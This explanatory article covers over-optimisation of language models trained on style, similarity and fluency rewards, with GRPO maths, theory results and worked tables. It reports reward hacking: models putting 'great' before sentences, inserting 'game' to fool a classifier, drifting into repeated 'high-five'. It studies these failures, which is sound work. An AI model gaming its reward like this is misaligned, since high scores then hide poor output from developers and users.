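# Over-optimisation of a language model against several proxy rewards: style, semantic similarity and fluency

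## How is a language model trained on style, similarity and fluency scores together?

Text style transfer means rewriting a text in a different style while keeping its meaning. The standard example is making a casual message formal; others are simplifying a text and removing insults from a comment. Developers often train a language model to do this using automatic scores, typically one for the target style, one for similarity in meaning to the source and one for fluency. Each score is a proxy reward, a number that stands in for a quality that is hard to measure. If the model is trained hard enough on these scores, they can all rise while the text gets worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

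### A sentence to rewrite

*XFORMAL* (2021), a benchmark for formality transfer in several languages, gives its crowd workers an example. The informal source is "Wow, I am very dumb in my observation skills", and a good formal rewrite is "I do not have good observation skills." Only swapping "dumb" for "foolish" is bad because the sentence stays informal. "I am very unintelligent and I don't have good observation skills" is also bad because it changes the meaning. The writer admitted to missing things, not to low intelligence in general.

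With enough pairs like the good one, the developer could train the model by plain imitation, showing it each source and raising the probability of the human rewrite. Formality comes closest to having enough pairs. Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, released 110,000 pairs of informal and formal sentences, then the largest such collection for any style, and wrote that the lack of anything similar for other styles had blocked progress. *Text Style Transfer*, a survey by Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020), describes an older set of 30,000 pairs taken from Shakespeare's plays and their modern translations. Most styles have no such translations. A company can collect plenty of replies in its own house tone, for example, but nobody has written the same replies in a different tone.

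Data like this, with texts in each style but no matched pairs, is called "non-parallel" and is still common. *RT-SFT* (2026), for example, makes its own pairs by translating sentences into another language and back. The alternative to making pairs is to train without correct answers and score whatever the model writes.

### The three scores

The style score is usually the probability that a classifier gives to the target style. The classifier can be trained on non-parallel data because it only needs sentences labelled by style. In *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization*, Liu and May (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model for analysing text. They used its output, which ranges from 0 to 1, as the score.

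The similarity score compares the output with the source. One common method turns each sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that puts sentences of similar meaning close together, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\text{sim}(x,y)=\frac{u_x\cdot u_y}{\lVert u_x\rVert\,\lVert u_y\rVert}$$

Here $u_x$ and $u_y$ are the embeddings of source and output, and identical sentences score 1. The other method uses a second model that rewrites formal text as informal. If the formal output has kept the content, this model should recover the source from it, so the score is the probability the model assigns to the source given the output. Luo, Li and colleagues (2019) used this method in *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*. Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020) preferred the cosine in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*,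 arguing that reconstruction can be only weakly related to how much content is preserved.

For fluency the traditional number is perplexity. A language model gives a probability $p$ to a sentence of $M$ words, and

$$\text{PPL}=p(w_1,\ldots,w_M)^{-1/M}$$

so that lower is better. A perplexity of 50 means, roughly, that the model was as unsure at each word as if it had 50 equally likely options. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, surveyed 23 papers and found that only ten measured fluency at all, nine of them by perplexity. They thought it a poor measure. It has no upper bound, and unnatural sentences made of common words tend to get a low value. Their replacement was a classifier trained on CoLA, a corpus of sentences with judgments of grammatical acceptability, and Liu and May later used a classifier of that kind as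 a reward.

Developers combine the scores because a useless text can easily do well on any one of them. Krishna and colleagues describe a Shakespeare system that answers every input with "Wherefore art thou Romeo?" and does well on style and fluency. Copying the input does well on similarity and fluency. On the formality data, they found that copies scored 5.2% on style accuracy, 88.4% on fluency and 80.1 on similarity to a human rewrite. Newer classifiers give similar results. In *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025), copied informal sentences scored 0.064 for formal style and 0.746 for fluency (CoLA), while human rewrites scored 0.921 and 0.925.

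The scores easily separate a copy from a good rewrite, but they are less reliable for finer judgments. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025), classifier confidence correlated with human ratings of style at 0.51 for English sentiment transfer (turning a negative review positive, or the reverse), which leaves about three quarters of the variation in the ratings unexplained. Perplexity from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had only a limited correlation with human ratings of fluency.

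### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It gives a probability distribution over outputs for each input. A training step starts by sampling several outputs from the policy for the same input. Suppose it samples these four for the XFORMAL sentence, with scores invented for illustration.

| Output | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Combined reward | Advantage |
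|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source, copied | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 | −1.07 |
| The copy with "foolish" for "dumb" | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1.01 | −0.87 |
| "I do not have good observation skills." | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.83 | +1.28 |
| "I am very unintelligent and I don't have good observation skills." | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.59 | +0.66 |

The training algorithm needs one number per output, so the developer picks an aggregation rule, a formula that turns several scores into one. The table uses the weights of Gong, Bhat, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus*:

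$$r = 1.0\,f_{\text{style}} + 0.5\,f_{\text{semantic}} + 0.5\,f_{\text{lm}}$$

where $f_{\text{semantic}}$ is the similarity score and $f_{\text{lm}}$ the fluency score. They set the weights heuristically. Their similarity score was a negative distance and their fluency score a log-probability, each divided by sentence length, so the table borrows the weights and not the units. Other developers multiply the scores instead.

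Next comes the advantage, which measures how much better an output scored than the others for the same input. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, computes it from the group of $G$ samples alone:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

In the table the mean is 1.34 and the standard deviation is 0.38. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The good rewrite gains most, as it should, but the "unintelligent" sentence also gains, although its meaning is wrong. Its similarity score is even slightly higher than the good rewrite's, which is plausible for an embedding cosine because it keeps more of the source's wording. The calculation does not account for the insult. Because the advantage is relative, even a bad output gains if it scores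 above the group's mean. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says GRPO often uses many more samples per prompt than older methods because it relies on this comparison. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt.

The full objective that GRPO maximises is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\;\underset{i}{\text{mean}}\;\underset{t}{\text{mean}}\,\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}$$

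The inner mean is over the tokens $t$ (words or pieces of words) of one output, the outer mean is over the $G$ outputs $i$ in the group, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over source texts and samples. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current policy's probability for a token divided by the probability it had when the policy drew the sample. Multiplying this ratio by the advantage makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio far from 1 in a single update.

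The last term is the KL penalty. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reward training, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from it. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence token by token as $q-\log q-1$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. This estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$, which was 0.04 in that work, sets the strength of the penalty. In PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO is based, developers subtract the penalty from the reward itself, and *DeepSeekMath* calls this the standard approach to mitigating over-optimisation. The reference model already writes sensible text, so staying near it should keep the policy away from strange outputs that happen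 to score well.

*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses the same advantage formula without a KL penalty, but it trains on mathematics with tools, where a rule-based verifier supplies the reward. Omitting the penalty is riskier for rewriting, because a style classifier is much easier to exploit than a verifier. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies GRPO to a closer task, with a reward weighted 0.6 for style, 0.3 for content and 0.1 for completeness. In its experiments, a smaller KL coefficient $\beta$ generally gave a higher final reward. This would be expected from loosening the constraint, and it doesn't show whether the stories were any better.

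GRPO is one way to optimise for the scores. Preference optimisation takes pairs of outputs for the same input and trains the policy directly to favour the better one, relative to the reference model, as in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Best-of-n selection draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest combined score, which optimises for the scores even when no training follows. Liu and May use both. They pick the best of several rewrites to build their first training set, then form preference pairs from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring samples.

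### How the fluency reward came in

Many early systems for non-parallel data tried to separate content from style inside the network and then recombine the content with a new style. These systems often did nothing specific to make the output fluent. To improve fluency, Pang and Gimpel (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, added a training loss from a language model of the target style. Gong and colleagues combined style, similarity and fluency into a single reinforcement-learning reward, so the scores no longer had to be differentiable and could come from any program that returns a number.

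Gong and colleagues used a small recurrent network as the generator. The three scoring modules could only handle complete sentences, so for each partial sentence the system sampled several endings, averaged their scores, and credited each word with the change in that average. Training the style classifier once beforehand was not enough to get outputs into the target style, so they kept retraining it during the run, using the generator's own sentences as counterexamples. Human raters gave the informal-to-formal rewrites 4.96 out of 6 for content and 5.33 for fluency. In one sentiment example, the system rewrote a complaint about crap fries and hard buns as "Love you fries, burgers, always fun burger, authentic!"

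Luo and colleagues rewarded only style and reconstruction, and combined the two scores with a harmonic mean. Citing earlier work, they wrote that reinforcement learning may find an unexpected way to get a high reward without producing readable text. To prevent this, they interleaved the reward training with ordinary imitation on artificial pairs. Each of their two models wrote inputs for the other, and the target was always a real human sentence. The imitation steps became rarer as training went on.

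A year later, Liu and colleagues used GPT-2, a much stronger generator, and saw this danger in practice. They added a fluency reward, the perplexity of the source minus that of the output, for two reasons. The style and similarity rewards had little effect on fluency. Also, without the extra rewards, the model learned on Yelp restaurant reviews to put one word of strong sentiment at the front of the sentence and change almost nothing else, as in "great this was my first stop in looking for a wedding dress". The classifier accepted 95.2% of this model's outputs, but only 58.4% after Liu and colleagues deleted the first word of each.

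Perplexity alone did not fix this, because one odd word at the start barely changes the average over a sentence. So they added a fourth reward for naturalness, from a discriminator that learns during training to tell the model's outputs from real sentences. With both additions, style accuracy was 94.2%, or 88.2% with the first word removed. The model that used the trick had scored slightly higher on style than the repaired one and tied with it on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human rewrites, so choosing by those scores would not have favoured the better model.

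Liu and colleagues found a different failure on Amazon product reviews. In that dataset, "game" appears mostly in negative reviews and "phone" mostly in positive ones, and a classifier that stayed fixed during training had learned this pattern. The model exploited it when rewriting 500 positive reviews as negative ones, using "game" 291 times in sentences such as "i made beef bolognese in the game and it turned out wonderfully". Updating the classifier during training reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues also found reward weights that gave higher automatic scores than the ones they published, but higher scores did not always mean better human ratings, so they read outputs by hand before choosing the weights.

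Both failures come from sentiment transfer, where changing the "style" arguably changes the meaning too, as Hu and colleagues note. Liu and colleagues also trained on formality but reported no such failures there, so extending the lesson to formal rewriting is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A separate fluency reward became common anyway. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022) scored every token separately, with weights of 2.0 for style, 1.0 for content and 0.5 for fluency. They justified the fluency reward by noting that content measures don't track human ratings of fluency.

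### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997, writing about university audits: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, a sentence that the classifier calls positive usually is positive before the language model is trained against that classifier, but afterwards it may be a negative sentence with "great" in front.

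True quality is how good the text is by the standard its users care about, which training never measures directly. Over-optimisation means raising a proxy reward past the point where true quality stops improving and begins to fall. Showing it requires tracking both the proxy and an independent estimate of quality over the course of training. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward through behaviour the designer did not want, and a single output can show it. The "great" trick is clearly reward hacking. Whether it was also over-optimisation in the strict sense depends on whether the rewrites had been getting better before the trick took over, and Liu and colleagues did not publish an independent quality curve that would show this.

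Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) found a trade-off between these scores in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to edit online arguments that were abusive, unserious or unclear. With a reward for appropriateness alone, the share of edited arguments that their classifier accepted rose from 40% to 90%, but similarity to the original, measured by the embedding-based BERTScore, fell from 0.71 to 0.33. Fluency improved on perplexity, from 48.7 to 20.0, but the share of individual edits that passed a separate grammar check fell from 66% to 49%. Adding rewards for similarity, fluency and human-like edit patterns raised BERTScore to 0.74 but lowered the acceptance rate to 42%.

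Human ratings complicate the conclusion that the full reward fixes the problems of the appropriateness-only run. Ziegenbein and colleagues ran the model trained on the full reward on its own output eleven times. Between the first and last rounds, similarity to the original argument fell by 0.24 and fluency got worse. Yet raters who compared versions for overall quality put the eleventh-round text first 82% of the time, against 9% for the first-round text. The similarity score had penalised some changes that readers apparently wanted. Ziegenbein and colleagues note in their caveat about proxy metrics that correcting a highly inappropriate argument may require changing much of its meaning.

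## Why can raising the measured qualities lower the unmeasured ones?

When Ziegenbein and colleagues rewarded only appropriateness, the edited arguments lost more than half of their measured similarity to the originals. Similarity recovered once they rewarded it too. But developers can't reward every quality that matters, because readers want more from a text than anyone knows how to score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes reward hacking partly to this compression of a rich goal into a few numbers and partly to optimisation, which amplifies any mismatch between those numbers and the goal.

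### Qualities that share a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete goal does harm in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1,\ldots,s_L$, and their utility $U(s)$ rises with each one. A robot optimises a proxy utility that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J<L$. All the attributes draw on shared resources. A state is feasible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so when $C(s)=0$ the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute $s_i$ also has a minimum value, $b_i$.

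If the optimisation settles on a final state, every unrewarded attribute is at its minimum in that state. Suppose an unrewarded attribute $k$ were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. The proxy does not depend on $k$, so this swap would increase the proxy, which means the state was not final. This happens even if the proxy only ignores attribute $k$ and does not penalise it.

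An attribute at its floor may still be tolerable, so this result alone doesn't prove harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add two conditions. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it infeasible or undesirable. Formally, the set of states with $C(s)\le 0$ and $U(s)\ge u$ must be compact (closed and bounded) for every utility level $u$. Second, the floor of an unrewarded attribute must be low enough. If both conditions hold, fully optimising any incomplete proxy brings utility down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is. Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds, since each further gain in a rewarded attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it uses.

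Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When the system optimises only revenue and engagement quality, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

The same arithmetic applies to rewriting. Suppose readers care equally about seven qualities. Training rewards style, similarity and fluency, and ignores exact facts, tone, logic and variety. Suppose also that the squares of the seven values sum to 7, that no value can fall below zero, and that the model starts out weak on the rewarded qualities.

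| Stage | Each rewarded quality | Each unrewarded quality | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Best balance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Full optimisation | 1.53 | 0.00 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Early training helps because the model had put too little weight on style. Past the best balance, each gain in the proxy takes more away from the other four qualities than it adds.

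Raising the measured qualities can lower an unmeasured one without reducing it to its minimum. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In the paper, a language model divides a fixed amount of effort among qualities. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 describes how far the scores drive its behaviour, and the designer's real aims drive the rest. An unmeasured quality that users value at $w_i$ then has an effective weight of only $(1-\lambda)w_i$. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, the quality gets a fifth of the weight users give it. The model puts too little effort into that quality but still puts in some, provided the first bit of effort on each quality is productive enough. This may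 describe a pretrained language model better than a fall to the minimum does, since such a model starts with good qualities that nobody scores.

### A limited number of words

In a rewrite, the most visible shared resource is length. Take the message "sorry, can't do 3 on tuesday cos my kid's sick, thursday?" Here are two formal versions, each fifteen words long:

- "My child is ill, so I cannot meet on Tuesday at three. Is Thursday possible?"
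- "I regret to inform you that I shall be unable to attend the scheduled meeting."

The version that begins with "I regret" sounds more formal, but its formal phrasing leaves no room for the day, the time, the reason or the suggestion of Thursday. The similarity score should reflect some of this loss, since the overall meaning has changed, but it is a single number for the whole sentence and doesn't separately measure whether the meeting time was kept. The other version keeps the facts and the logic (the word "so") but drops the apology. With no limit on length, a writer could keep everything, and the trade-off would be weaker.

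Variety suffers for another reason. Each of the three scores is calculated from a single output, so none of them measures how much outputs differ from one another. If "I regret to inform you" scores well in one message, it will probably score well in the next, and no score falls when every reply begins the same way.

The results of Ziegenbein and colleagues partly fit the budget model, since similarity and appropriateness traded off against each other. But perplexity improved even without a reward for it, so the qualities do not all compete. The claim that utility can fall without limit also applies poorly to text, because there is a limit to how bad a short rewrite can be.

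### Hackable pairs of rewards

The budget model assumes scarcity. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, dropped that assumption and asked whether increasing a proxy could ever reduce the true reward. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

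$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves one reward and worsens the other. If this is true of no two policies, the pair of rewards is unhackable, and the developer can increase the proxy without lowering the other reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. The proxy and the owner's true reward are therefore a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because any plan that scores higher than another on the proxy cleans at least as many rooms.

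The two-room proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, it earns 0.6 from both the proxy and the owner. If it always cleans the kitchen, and the attic half the time, it earns less from the proxy (0.5) but more from the owner (1.5). Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that may randomise, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy does not remove the problem. A language model is a randomised policy, so any realistic combination of style, similarity and fluency is hackable with respect to what readers want.

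The "great" trick that Liu and colleagues found is close to a real example, because the model that used it scored higher on style than the repaired model but was plainly worse at rewriting.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable if there is even one pair of policies in which the worse policy scores higher on the proxy. Training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and point out that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

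### Ordinary text and rare text

Developers choose a proxy because it works on the text they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy in this way, as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the language model before reward training. Its definition of reward hacking is strict: hacking occurs only when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

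In one case, Laidlaw and colleagues used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true aim is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. When the researchers optimised average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps of a motorway, so that traffic already on it moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the data in which speed looked like a good proxy contained almost no such cases.

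A developer tests a style classifier on human sentences and perhaps on some ordinary rewrites. Its accuracy on these gives little information about how well it scores sentences that people rarely write, such as a complaint with "great" in front. It scores some of these sentences far too high. Because they are rare in the test data, they hardly affect the measured correlation. But training favours high scores whether or not they are deserved, so these sentences become common in the language model's output.

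Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a language model, though not on style rewriting. They used a large reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The true reward fell from 16.37 for the base model to 9.16 after training on the proxy with no penalty for moving away from the base. Because the "true" reward is itself a model, this shows that a proxy can diverge from a better proxy.

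### A worked example

The KL penalty makes it possible to calculate exactly how a rare mistake takes over. For one source text, training with the penalty looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the combined proxy reward of output $y$. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the standard derivation. Set the derivative for each $\pi(y)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\eta$ that keeps the probabilities summing to one:

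$$r(y)-\beta\left(1+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)+\eta=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy therefore multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by an exponential of its reward. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty and shifts more probability towards high-scoring outputs.

Suppose the reference model can produce three rewrites of the message about Tuesday. The proxy is the average of the style, similarity and fluency scores. The numbers are invented.

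| Output | Reference probability | Proxy | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Can't do Tuesday at 3 because my kid is sick. Thursday?" | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B: "My child is ill, so I cannot meet on Tuesday at three. Is Thursday possible?" | 0.38 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C: "I regret to inform you that I cannot attend on Thursday at three. Would Tuesday be convenient?" | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Output C is very formal and fluent and uses the right words, but it has swapped the days. The formula gives these results:

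| Policy | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected proxy | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.31 |

The proxy reward rises throughout. True quality rises while probability is moving mainly from A to B, peaks near $\beta=0.2$, and then falls as probability shifts to C. B starts out 19 times as likely as C, but C's proxy reward is 0.2 higher, which multiplies the ratio of C's probability to B's by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. That factor is 2.7 at $\beta=0.2$ and 55 at $\beta=0.05$. B and C are equally likely at $\beta\approx0.068$.

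As $1/\beta$ increases, the expected proxy grows at a rate equal to its variance under the current policy, which is never negative. Expected true quality changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy under the same policy, so quality starts to fall when that covariance becomes negative. Here the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.63 for the reference model, about zero at $\beta=0.2$ and −0.99 at $\beta=0.05$. A developer who measured the correlation only before training would therefore have concluded that the proxy was reasonably good.

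Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that connects this initial correlation, $\kappa$, to the possible damage. If $\Delta$ is the change from the base policy and $\sigma$ the standard deviation under the base policy, then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved, and it grows very quickly when a rare output becomes common. In the example, the bound guarantees a gain in true quality of at least 0.04 at $\beta=0.2$, and the actual gain is 0.05. At $\beta=0.1$ the bound allows a loss of up to 0.034, and the actual loss is 0.032.

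The smaller the mistake in the reward, the lower $\beta$ must fall before it does damage. Gans gives a similar example of a rare output, also at 2%, whose reward is only 0.02 above that of the best output. By the same formula, $\beta$ has to fall to about 0.006 before the two are equally likely. These values of $\beta$ can't be compared with the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. The formula also describes the result of perfect optimisation, and real training may stop well before that.

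### When no harm follows

The swap argument fails if lowering an unrewarded quality frees nothing for the rewarded ones. Some qualities of a text are complements, meaning they improve together. Repairing a garbled sentence can clarify its logic as well as raise its fluency score. Copying a date exactly improves both accuracy and similarity, and takes no more words than getting it wrong. Wang and Huang's model leaves this out because each quality in it comes from a separate effort.

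Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify cases where optimising the proxy is safe. If the unrewarded attributes stay constant and the proxy weights the others as the person does, any increase in the proxy also increases utility. If the unrewarded attributes can change, small steps still increase utility as long as the proxy covers the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use, and the robot lowers other attributes only to raise these. The developer then has to revise the proxy when different attributes come to matter most. Under this result, rewarding style is a sensible first step for a model that writes casually when users want formality, but it becomes less sensible as the style improves.

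Errors in the proxy can also be harmless. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort them by their effect on policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO. In the simplest version of their analysis, each output has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y)=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

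where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. An output whose reward is below the average generally loses probability, so it rarely matters whether its score is exactly right. If the classifier gives a clumsy rewrite 0.3 when it deserves 0.1, training will usually avoid it anyway.

A reward error on a very unlikely output is also harmless for a time, because the growth of the output's logit is multiplied by the output's probability. In the worked example, B's logit at first grows about nine times as fast as C's, although C has the higher reward. B starts to lose ground only when the average reward passes 0.8. Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on sufficiently unlikely outputs, training on either gives nearly the same policy up to a chosen time. But the longer that time, the more unlikely the outputs must be, with the required probability shrinking exponentially.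 An output with a 2% chance is not unlikely enough. With 64 samples per source, as in *DeepSeekMath*, it would appear at least once in 73% of groups.

Some errors in the reward can help training. Shang and colleagues show that training can get stuck on a mediocre output that is much more likely than the best one, because the mediocre output gains probability first and progress then nearly stops. In one simulation, the best output was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. When they wrongly scored the mediocre output at −1, the policy learned the best one without getting stuck. They saw a related effect when training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two formatting instructions at once, where giving half credit for each could leave it following only the easier one. For rewriting, this suggests that a classifier that scores half-formal sentences too low might do less damage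 than one that scores strange sentences too high, though none of their experiments trained on style.

The proofs assume a simplified model, exact gradients and a single input. Shang and colleagues tested the theory in practice by training four language models with 13 reward models. They then adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore errors that are harmless according to their theory. The adjusted measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would give the best results, but its correlation with the true improvement stayed below 0.4, so the theory is still far from enough to certify a style classifier as safe.

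The method of optimisation matters too. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) compared training, selection and prompting on an exact model with five possible outputs and an initial true reward of 0.31. Training was the same exponential tilt as above, with $\beta$ going down to 0.05, selection was best-of-n with $n$ up to 4,096, and prompting was a tilt of limited strength in a single fixed direction. Wahi applied each method to two flawed proxies. Proxy A overrates two rare, poor outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common output, which is worthless.

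| Method | Proxy A: peak true reward | Proxy A: final true reward | Proxy B: final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | – | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, the limited reach of prompting kept it away from the worst outputs. This limit did not help with proxy B, because the overrated output was already common. Wahi concludes that no method is always safest, and that the distance a policy moves does not by itself determine the damage. A proxy that overrates every output by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. The example uses only five invented outputs, so it cannot show how often either kind of flaw occurs in real scorers, and an actual prompt may not behave like a tilt in one direction.

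Wahi's numbers also show that checking a proxy on ordinary outputs can fail to reveal how it will behave under optimisation. Under the initial policy, proxy A has a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward, and proxy B a correlation of −0.43. A developer who compared scores with human ratings before training would probably reject B and accept A. Whether A then does harm depends on how hard the developer optimises. Keeping the best of 8 outputs by proxy A more than doubles the true reward, to 0.68, but with the best of 64 it falls back to 0.35.

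## How can each score rise while the text gets worse?

Wahi's proxy A caused harm because it scored some rare outputs far too high. For a rewriting model, the sentences that a style classifier overrates are different from those that a similarity or fluency score overrates.

### Style: marker words and stock phrases

A style classifier learns whatever separates its two sets of training sentences, and only part of that is style. In an example from Hu and colleagues, most people love pizza, so food reviews that mention it are probably positive, and a sentiment classifier can learn to treat the word "pizza" as evidence of positive sentiment. A model trained against that classifier can then raise its score by mentioning pizza. The "game" sentences that Liu and colleagues found in rewritten Amazon reviews came from this kind of accidental correlation in the data.

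A classifier's decision often depends mostly on a few words. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore chose which words to reward for style using the classifier's attention weights, which indicate how much each word contributes to its output. The words with the highest weights each received a reward equal to the classifier's probability for the target style minus 0.5, and the other words received none. This gives the model precise information about which words matter, but if the classifier relies on the wrong words, those words receive the reward.

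*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* uses the term "survivor features" for surface traits that still affect the score after a complex preference is reduced to a single number. Inflated politeness is one of its examples. In formal rewriting, the stock opening "I regret to inform you" would be another.

A text can pass separate checks for several attributes and still be poor. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write scientific abstracts with specified attributes, such as the research area, the organism and the type of data. A checker tested each attribute separately. One output was a single summary sentence that scored 8 out of 8. The word "Drosophila" satisfied the check for the organism, and "We experimentally evaluated" satisfied the check for laboratory work. The sentence lacked the length, detail and style of a real abstract.

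*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026) describes how a rewriting model drifted into stock phrases. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite English sentences so that translation systems would handle them badly. The main reward was the estimated drop in translation quality, and smaller rewards covered similarity, grammar and length. If a style classifier replaced the main reward, this would be an ordinary style-transfer setup.

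One source text predicted that Guinness would lose its cool this year and ended "Cheers to that!" After 2,000 training steps, the model wrote that Guinness "gets its mojo whacked", which is odd but readable. After 2,500 steps the rewrite ended with "high-five to that", and after 3,000 it was only "high-five" repeated seven times. The same repetition appeared across the dataset. The most common word pair in the original texts was "go to", which appeared 29 times, but at step 3,500 it was "high high", which appeared 1,965 times. Meanwhile, the translation scores mostly kept moving in the rewarded direction.

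### What happened when developers lowered toxicity scores

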